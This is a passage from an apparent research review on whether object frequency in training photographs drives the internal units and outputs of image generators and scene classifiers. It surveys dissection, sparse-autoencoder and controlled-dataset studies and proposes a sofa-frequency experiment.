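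To check two of their findings, Bohacek and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o write 50 prompts that explicitly asked for each concept, and generated five images per prompt. Kandinsky generally failed to draw a complete bird feeder, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded. The results were reversed for shiny DVDs. Poor captions cannot explain these two failures, but the test covers only two of the 32,000 concepts.

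The settings may also have affected the comparison. Bohacek and colleagues generated all the images at 512×512 pixels, but the PixArt version they used was, judging by its name, probably designed for 1,024 pixels. They also set guidance, which controls how closely images follow the prompt, to 7.5 for three models and 4.0 for Kandinsky. Stronger guidance usually reduces the variety of a model's images, so some of the differences between Kandinsky and the other models may come from this setting.

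Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can miss any concept that DINOv2 or the autoencoder represents poorly. The autoencoder was trained on ImageNet, whose labels cover far fewer objects per image than ADE20K's, so it may be less suited to the small objects in a crowded room.

Activations can also differ because generated images have different textures, even if they contain the right objects. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that text-to-image models still reproduce fine texture poorly, and that removing texture from the images narrowed the gap between real and generated ones. In *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026), images from Google's Nano Banana Pro formed a separate group from real scientific figures in CLIP's features. The generated images had more fine detail than the real figures, which made them artificially sharp. A concept such as "wood texture" could therefore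 score high because the model draws wood too sharply, even if it doesn't draw wood too often.

### Later methods and newer models

The four models in the blindspots study date from 2022 and 2023. Image generation has advanced a great deal since then, but newer models do not necessarily match real photographs better. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* also trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on real ones, and found that accuracy fell progressively with newer image models. This result concerns how useful the images are as training data and does not identify which objects are missing.

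Some later work compares named attributes. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2023), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, score how strongly each image shows an attribute and compare the distributions of these scores in training and generated images. Their second measure does the same for pairs of attributes, and they used it to identify a GAN that drew babies with beards despite competitive standard quality scores. They also found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 captured attributes better than version 2.1, which is consistent with Bohacek and colleagues' finding that 2.1 leans more strongly towards omission. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) makes the same two comparisons but scores attribute strength differently. Both methods need a list of attributes in advance, so a researcher could apply them to the objects in a scene but would not discover unlisted objects.

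Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, instead search for differences between two sets of images without such a list. They process both sets with CLIP and a sparse autoencoder, and compare the whole distribution of each feature's activation instead of only its average. If $\pi_j^A$ and $\pi_j^B$ are the distributions of feature $j$ in the two sets, and $\eta_j$ is their even mixture, the difference is

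$$\mathrm{JSD}_j = \tfrac12 D(\pi_j^A\,\Vert\,\eta_j) + \tfrac12 D(\pi_j^B\,\Vert\,\eta_j)$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sign of the difference between the averages then shows which set has more of the feature.

To test the method, Flora and colleagues built pairs of photograph collections with a known difference. In one pair, for example, both collections contained dogs, but only the first had dogs with surfboards and only the second had dogs with motorcycles. They scored the suggested differences by how similar their words were to the correct answers, with 1 being a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.55, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff, an earlier method that captions images. Their method's accuracy did not depend reliably on how rare the missing object was.

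The autoencoder can still miss objects that have no feature in its dictionary. Flora and colleagues therefore added a second search, in which they trained a classifier to find the images most typical of each set and used a language model to compare those images' captions. Combining the two searches raised the average similarity to 0.68. These tests used only photographs, but the method could also compare a generator's images with its training set. That would require the training images, which the developers of the leading commercial models generally do not release.

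Studying a model's internal features alongside its images can reveal content that the output ranking makes look unimportant. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, train sparse autoencoders on the activity of diffusion models and look for features that are rarely active but have a distinct meaning. They cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL as well as FLUX.1-schnell. For a given prompt, feature $i$ receives the score

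$$s_i = d_i\,(1-\nu_i)$$

where $\nu_i$ is the share of generated images in which the feature is active. The distinctiveness $d_i$ measures how far the images that activate it differ from the average image, according to CLIP. Sreelatha and colleagues rescale both values to lie between 0 and 1. A feature with $\nu_i = 0.02$ and $d_i = 0.8$ scores 0.78. One that is equally rare but has a distinctiveness of only 0.05 scores 0.05, which filters out many features that are rare because they are noise.

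For images of doctors, for example, the model has one feature for female doctors and another for doctors in suits, although such content would rank near the bottom in a count of the objects or attributes in the images. The definition of rarity uses the model's own images, not its training data, so a high score does not prove that the model generates something less often than it should. The definition also excludes anything the model never generates for the prompt, which is what layer inversion was designed to find.

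## Separating the effect of object frequency from other causes

A living-room generator has many units for sofas, and sofas are common in photographs of living rooms. But sofas are also large, come in many shapes and help people tell a living room from a kitchen. Any of these properties could explain why the generator has so many sofa units. To find out which one matters, researchers have to change one property of the training data and keep the others the same.

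### Five explanations and what they predict

Frequency and area are easy to confuse. Let $f_c$ be the share of photographs that contain object class $c$, and $m_c$ the average share of the picture that the object covers in those photographs. Its share of all the pixels in the training set is then

$$a_c = f_c\, m_c$$

Sofas that appear in 60 percent of the photographs and cover 10 percent of each take up 6 percent of all pixels. So do sofas that appear in 30 percent of the photographs and cover 20 percent of each. Comparing two such training sets would separate the effect of frequency from that of total area. Other changes would test the remaining explanations:

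| Possible reason for the many sofa units | Change to the training | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Sofas appear in many photographs | Halve the number of photographs with sofas, but use ones in which the sofas are twice as large | Fewer sofa units |
| Sofas cover many pixels in total | The same change | No change |
| Sofas distinguish living rooms from other places | Add another type of place with sofas, such as hotel lobbies | Fewer sofa units in a network that has to tell the places apart |
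| Sofas vary in appearance | Keep their frequency and size, but use only grey two-seaters | Fewer sofa units |
| The network or its training objective favours such objects | Train a different network on the same photographs | A different number of sofa units |

Several of these causes may act together. The last one has some effect, since the three versions of the Progressive GAN for bedrooms had different numbers of matching units. One scene classifier had separate units for different types of lamp, which is some evidence that variety also has an effect. Neither result shows how much an object's unit count depends on its frequency.

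### Scene classifiers favour objects that identify places

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* contains the best-known test of object frequency against another explanation. It compares two classifiers with the same architecture, one trained to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 types of place and the other trained to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. For each unit, paid workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly, named their common theme and marked any regions that did not fit.

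The last convolutional stage has 256 units in both networks. In a later talk, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou counts 151 object detectors in the Places network and 59 in the ImageNet network. The original paper mentions 115 units in the Places network that do not detect objects, which would leave 141 that do, though 115 may be a mistake for 105. On either count, the Places network has more than twice as many object detectors, although it was trained without object labels. The ImageNet network has more units that detect parts of objects, which may explain some of the difference.

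The object class with the most units also differs, with 15 units for buildings in the Places network and 15 for dogs in the ImageNet network. The difference could come from how often these objects appear in the photographs, but it could also come from the tasks, because ImageNet has many breeds of dog to tell apart. Since the photographs and the task changed together, the comparison cannot separate an object's frequency from its usefulness for the task.

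To separate the effect of object frequency from other causes, the researchers compared object classes within the Places network. They used SUN, a collection of scene photographs with labelled objects, to measure how often each class occurs and how useful it is for recognising places. They measured usefulness by counting the types of place for which that object is the most informative. The number of units per class had a correlation of 0.54 with frequency and 0.84 with usefulness.

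The two properties probably overlap, because an object that hardly ever occurs can't identify many places. A partial correlation estimates how strongly frequency is related to the number of units among objects that are equally useful. If $r_{Nf} = 0.54$ is the correlation of units with frequency, $r_{Nd} = 0.84$ that of units with usefulness, and $r_{fd}$ that of frequency with usefulness, it is

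$$r_{Nf\cdot d} = \frac{r_{Nf} - r_{Nd}\,r_{fd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Nd}^2)(1-r_{fd}^2)}}$$

The answer depends heavily on $r_{fd}$:

| Correlation of frequency with usefulness | Units and frequency, at equal usefulness | Units and usefulness, at equal frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

In every row, usefulness remains strongly related to the number of units, but frequency may have a substantial separate effect or none. The frequencies also come from SUN rather than the network's training photographs, which could lower the correlation between frequency and the number of units if the two collections differ.

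An experiment with edited photographs supports the idea that an object's usefulness matters. The researchers removed labelled objects from each photograph one at a time until the network misclassified it. At each step, they removed the object whose loss least reduced the score for the correct type of place. The bed was among the last objects left in 87 percent of bedroom photographs, compared with 28 percent for walls and 21 percent for windows. Walls and windows are the two most common classes in SUN, but the network could usually recognise a bedroom without them.

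### Why generators may differ from classifiers

A classifier can ignore anything that doesn't help it choose a label, but a generator has to draw the whole room. This includes walls that look the same in every kind of room, because a badly drawn wall would help the discriminator identify the image as generated.

There is also a more basic difference. Psychologists call an object diagnostic if it reveals the type of place. For an object $c$ and a scene category $s$, Bayes' rule gives its diagnosticity as

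$$P(s \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(c \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

The denominator includes all the other categories $s'$. Suppose that 80 percent of home kitchens and 2 percent of dining rooms contain a stove, and that there are equally many photographs of both. A photograph with a stove then shows a home kitchen with probability 0.80/0.82, or about 98 percent. Replacing the dining rooms with restaurant kitchens, 90 percent of which contain a stove, lowers this to 0.80/1.70, or about 47 percent. Stoves would then be less useful to a classifier. A generator trained only on the home kitchens would receive the same photographs as before, so the change could not affect its stove units.

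Diagnosticity therefore cannot directly explain the unit counts of a generator trained on one scene category. It can still correlate with them, because its numerator includes $P(c \mid s)$, the object's frequency within the category. Diagnosticity could have a direct effect in a generator trained on several categories, especially one that receives the category as an input, since that generator has to draw the right objects for each label.

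In a single-category GAN, the closest equivalent of an object's usefulness is how much it helps the discriminator tell generated images from real ones. This changes during training. If the generator draws sofas badly, they are good evidence that an image is generated, and the discriminator's feedback pushes the generator to improve them. Once the sofas look right, another object may help the discriminator more. In principle, a difficult object could be represented by more units than its frequency would suggest.

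Ceilings rank high in the indoor generators, which fits this contrast with classifiers, since a ceiling hardly distinguishes a dining room from a conference room. This is weak evidence, though, because dissection is biased towards large objects.

### Anchor and diagnostic objects in generated rooms

Diagnostic objects may matter to the people who look at a generator's images even if they have no special status inside the generator. Kallmayer and Võ (2024), in *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization*, compared diagnostic objects with anchor objects, which are usually large and stationary and predict what lies near them and where. A sink, for example, predicts a toothbrush close by.

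Kallmayer and Võ used five Progressive GANs, each trained on one LSUN category: bedrooms, conference rooms, dining rooms, kitchens or living rooms. They generated 30 images from each, without removing bad ones, and added 30 photographs per category. They used a segmentation model to list the objects in every image, leaving out structural elements such as windows, walls, floors and doors. Each remaining object had a score for its diagnosticity and another for how often it serves as an anchor in that type of room, both derived from a large collection of labelled photographs. An image's score on each scale was the highest among its objects.

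In the first experiment, 50 participants saw each image for 50 or 500 milliseconds and judged whether it was real. They did only slightly better than chance after the short exposure and much better after the long one. The area under the curve, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, rose from 0.60 to 0.92. Images with higher anchor scores were more likely to seem real. In the second experiment, 44 other participants chose the type of room:

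| Effect of a higher score | Anchor score | Diagnosticity score |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the image to be real | 0.18 | No clear overall effect |
| Rating a generated image as realistic | 0.15 | −0.09, not significant |
| Naming the correct type of room | 0.01, not significant | 0.53 |

The figures are regression coefficients for an increase of one standard deviation. In the first and third rows, they are changes in log odds, so a coefficient of 0.53 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7, and one of 0.18 multiplies the odds of answering "real" by about 1.2. High diagnosticity made participants slightly less likely to mistake generated images for photographs.

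These results concern human perception of finished images, not the number of units inside the generators. Kallmayer and Võ relied on existing differences between images instead of adding or removing objects, so something else about rooms with strong anchors may have made them look real. They suggest that anchors contribute to a room's layout because of their size. If so, the effect may have little to do with predicting nearby objects.

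In an earlier experiment, *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, Wiesmann and Võ (2023) cut single objects out of 240 photographs and asked people which of 16 types of place each object came from. The 64 participants in the analysis were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. Their ratings of how diagnostic an object was and how well it served as an anchor overlapped, with a correlation of 0.55. Each rating predicted correct answers when used alone, but adding the anchor rating to diagnosticity did not significantly improve the prediction.

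In later experiments, Wiesmann and Võ found that the two most important properties were how frequently an object occurs in a type of place and how specific it is to that place. Diagnostic objects are therefore typically frequent too. Comparing beds with lamps in a bedroom generator would not show which property matters, because beds are both more frequent in bedrooms and more specific to them.

### Training sets with known contents

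In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) created images whose contents they could specify exactly, trained generators on them and measured how the generated images differed from the training images. They mostly used a WGAN-GP, and repeated the experiments with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images and reconstruct them. The training sets had between 100,000 and a million images, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the errors.

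In one experiment, every training image contained exactly six coloured dots in random places, but the generated images contained between four and nine. When trained on computer-rendered scenes that each contained two solid shapes, the generator also drew a varying number of shapes. The average number of objects stayed close to the number in the training images but tended to be slightly higher, and the counts varied more when that number was larger.

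Generators also blended similar values. Zhao and colleagues trained one on images of discs that were each either 30 or 40 percent red. It most often generated discs that were 35 percent red, although the training set contained none. When the training discs were either 30 or 90 percent red, the generator kept the two values separate. By analogy, a generator trained on dining tables with either four or six chairs might often draw five.

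The training objective affects these errors too. *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) repeated the experiment with six dots per image, and the generator produced images with two to eight. Adding images with the wrong number of dots as negative examples during training restricted the output to six. The generator was supposed to imitate the same images in both cases, so their contents alone do not determine how many objects appear.

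Current methods do not avoid the problem completely. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) trained a diffusion model on images of elephants and asked for a specific number of animals. The model drew the exact number 24.2 percent of the time for elephants and 22.0 percent of the time for rabbits, which were not in this training set. More variety in the training data did not help, since a model trained on 20 kinds of object had an accuracy of 21.0 percent on other kinds. Comparisons of rankings are safer when they measure whether an object is present rather than how many copies there are.

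Zhao and colleagues also limited which properties could occur together. In one dataset, they included between 10 and 400 of about 2,000 possible combinations of size, position and colour. Generators trained on only 10 or 20 combinations reproduced those and almost no others, while generators trained on about 100 produced many new ones. Results were nearly identical for networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters, and after halving or doubling the size of the training set, so the number of different combinations mattered more than the number of images.

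The generators produced nearly every combination in the training data, unlike the church generator that left out people. But this test was lenient. A combination counted as present if it occurred at least a tenth as often as the average combination in the training set, so a generator could produce a combination far too rarely and still pass.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues limited one rendered shape to a quarter of the possible colours in the training set, which also made it rarer than the other shapes. With 16 possible combinations of shape and colour, the generator drew it almost only in those colours. With 81 combinations, it drew the shape in all colours about equally often, but the shape was still about as common overall as in the training set.

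This is good evidence that output frequency can follow data frequency under simple conditions. It is weaker evidence about internal features, because Zhao and colleagues did not examine any units. Even if they had, the experiment would not have separated the effect of frequency from that of variety, because the rare shape was also the least varied one in the training data.

Frequencies are harder to control in the data for text-to-image models. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) searched the captions of LAION-2B, a very large collection of web images, for phrases that combine a number with an object and phrases that place one object relative to another. It reports that data are scarce for both numbers and spatial relations. If a model fails to generate seven chairs, the cause may therefore be a lack of examples, a difficulty with larger numbers, or both.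 For this reason, the paper also uses controlled training sets, including some in which certain concepts are deliberately rarer than others.

### Training on separate parts of one dataset

Another way to study the influence of the data is to change the photographs but keep their frequencies the same. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of diffusion models on subsets of a face dataset that had no images in common. They then started both models from the same random noise and compared the results:

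| Images in each subset | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each model reproduces its own training images |
| 1,000 | Images resemble a training image but have distortions |
| 100,000 | Both models generate nearly the same new image |

With enough data, the particular photographs a model received hardly mattered. The appendix adds results for LSUN bedrooms, so the approach is not limited to faces.

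Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two models on random subsets of one dataset, so both subsets contained nearly the same mixture of content. We would expect the models to agree if they learned this mixture, but their agreement doesn't show which aspect of the mixture it depends on. A test of object frequency would require one subset to contain more of some object than the other. The two models trained on random subsets would be a useful control, because they show how much difference to expect when the frequencies are nearly equal.

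The frequency of rare objects might still differ between the subsets, because an object found in one of every 10,000 photographs appears only about ten times in each subset of 100,000. A chance difference between such small counts would hardly affect the average similarity of the generated images.

Splitting the data also requires a large dataset. LSUN's 126,227 images of outdoor churches would give two subsets of about 63,000, fewer than the 100,000 at which the face models agreed. The face images also had a reduced resolution, and larger images may need more data. The bedroom and kitchen sets are much larger.

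Two models can produce nearly identical output from different internal features, so someone would have to dissect both to find out whether their internal rankings also agree.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found evidence that some of what a network represents comes from its design. Their models remove noise by adapting wave patterns to the outlines and smooth areas in each image, and they did this even when trained on artificial images for which other patterns would have been more efficient. This shows that training does not remove every bias built into a network, but it doesn't explain sofa units, because the wave patterns are not objects.

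### Frequency and the order of learning

Frequency may affect internal features indirectly, by determining what a network learns first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this with small networks trained to output several independent properties of an input, each through a separate output. The networks learned all the properties almost perfectly, so any difference in how strongly they represented two properties could not come from a difference in accuracy.

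They measured strength by trying to predict the activity $\phi(I)$ of a layer from the value $f(I)$ of one property of the input $I$:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f\, f(I) - \phi(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

Here $W_f$ is the best linear prediction, and the activity is measured relative to its mean. The result is the share of the layer's variance that the property explains.

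A network learned two properties, one present in 50 percent of its training data and the other in 10 percent, but the rarer one explained less of the variance in its activity. This experiment comes closest to directly testing how frequency affects internal features, but the measure may account for part of the difference. If a property is present in a share $p$ of the inputs and shifts the activity by a fixed amount $a$, it contributes a variance of $a^2 p(1-p)$. Even if the network responds equally strongly to both properties, the common one therefore contributes $0.25a^2$ and the rarer one $0.09a^2$.

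Lampinen and colleagues found that other causes had an effect when frequency did not differ. They compared a simple property, the value of a single input, with a difficult one, whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The simple property explained far more of the variance. Training on the difficult property first reduced the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when they also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs as part of the difficult property, because the network can compute that property from different intermediate steps.

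Similarly, a generator might build stoves from separate features for knobs, burners and oven doors. "Stove" could then have few units of its own, even though a lot of the network's activity is involved in generating stoves. A simple, uniform object such as the sky needs fewer steps. Merging the units for an object's parts, as in the kitchen rankings, would partly correct for this difference.

*Representation biases* (2025) reviews these results and notes similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. These biases may well occur in image generators too, although the 2024 study found that architecture and training method can weaken or even reverse some of them.

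*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) used artificial data in which each training example occurred only once, so repetition of whole examples cannot explain the order in which the models learned them. On average, the models reproduced examples made up of common features earlier in training than other examples. They also memorised low-level features before complete examples. A rare piece of furniture might therefore be easier to learn if its legs and panels also occur in common furniture, and counting only whole objects in the photographs would miss this advantage.

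*Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) studied models that generate sequences of symbols, such as text. In artificial strings with known rules, the models learned which symbols could follow one another before they learned how often each one did. If image generators behave the same way, a model examined early in training may already draw a rare object but not yet at the right frequency, which would be another reason to compare several checkpoints. However, a result about strings is only weak evidence about images.

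### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies changed the frequency of an object in the photographs for a scene generator and then counted its units. LSUN's living rooms would be suitable for such an experiment, since there are about 1.3 million of them. A segmentation model could find the sofas in each photograph, and researchers could then select four training sets of 200,000 photographs. The last three columns give invented unit counts for three explanations, assuming that set A leads to 20 sofa units and that the number grows in proportion to the cause:

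| Training set | Photographs with sofas | Average area in those photographs | Share of all pixels | If frequency matters | If total area matters | If size in each photograph matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 3% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 6% | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 6% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 60% | 20% | 12% | 40 | 80 | 40 |

The comparison between B and C is the most important one, because the frequency of sofas doubles while their total area stays the same. But if total area is fixed, a higher frequency necessarily means smaller sofas. Sets A and D are therefore needed to separate frequency from size. Researchers could estimate both effects together with

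$$\log N = \alpha + \beta_f \log f + \beta_m \log m$$

where $N$ is the number of sofa units, $f$ the share of photographs with sofas and $m$ their average area in those photographs. If only frequency matters, $\beta_f$ is positive and $\beta_m$ is zero. If total area matters, the two are equal.

To test the effect of variety, a fifth set could match C in frequency and area but contain only sofas that look alike. Another useful set would have sofas in nearly every photograph. According to the choice hypothesis, a generator needs separate control only over objects it sometimes leaves out, so the number of units might rise with frequency at first and then fall.

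Selecting photographs by their sofas can also change what else they show. When a sofa fills 20 percent of the picture, the view is often closer, with less ceiling and fewer windows. The researchers would need to choose photographs so that other common objects have about the same frequency and area in every set. If they can't, they could use computer-rendered rooms, as Zhao and colleagues did with simpler shapes. These would be somewhat less realistic but would allow exact control.

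Researchers would train at least four generators with different random seeds on each set, then repeat the comparison with a second architecture, such as a diffusion model. Objects whose frequency the selection did not change, such as curtains, provide another check, because their counts should differ no more between sets than between seeds.

All three rankings are necessary to interpret the result. The data ranking confirms that the selection changed the frequency of sofas and little else. The output ranking shows whether the generators learned the new frequency. If sofas are equally common in the images from B and C, the unit counts provide little evidence about how a network represents an object that it draws more often. If the output changes but the number of units doesn't, the generator can draw more sofas with the same units. There is evidence that frequency in the photographs leads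 to more internal features only if both the output and the number of units change in the same direction.

Dissection could produce a false effect of object frequency. Suppose a unit marks 40 percent of all sofa pixels and 2 percent of all other pixels. Its IoU is 0.24 if sofas cover 3 percent of the total image area and 0.35 if they cover 12 percent, although the unit marks the same percentages of sofa and other pixels in both cases. The researchers should therefore compare sets of generated images that have the same mix of sofa sizes and the same share of images without sofas. They should also ablate the sofa units to confirm that these units help to draw sofas.

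Training scene classifiers on the same living rooms and on other types of place would also test the effect of diagnosticity, which is how well an object identifies a type of place. The researchers could put sofas into more of the photographs of other places and leave the living rooms unchanged. If classifiers tend to represent diagnostic objects, one trained on the altered set should have fewer sofa units. The living-room generators would not need retraining, because their photographs would be the same.

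Five training sets with four seeds each already require 20 generators for one architecture. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes a cheaper way to estimate the influence of individual training images on a concept in a diffusion model. It defines the presence of a concept $c$ as the average probability that a generated image $x_0$ contains it,

$$p_\theta(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\big[p(c \mid x_0)\big]$$

and estimates how each training image affects this value. Researchers could use the estimates to find out whether photographs with large sofas contribute more than those with small ones, and choose the most informative training sets on that basis. The method estimates effects on generated images, however, so they would still have to retrain the generators to measure a change in the number of units.
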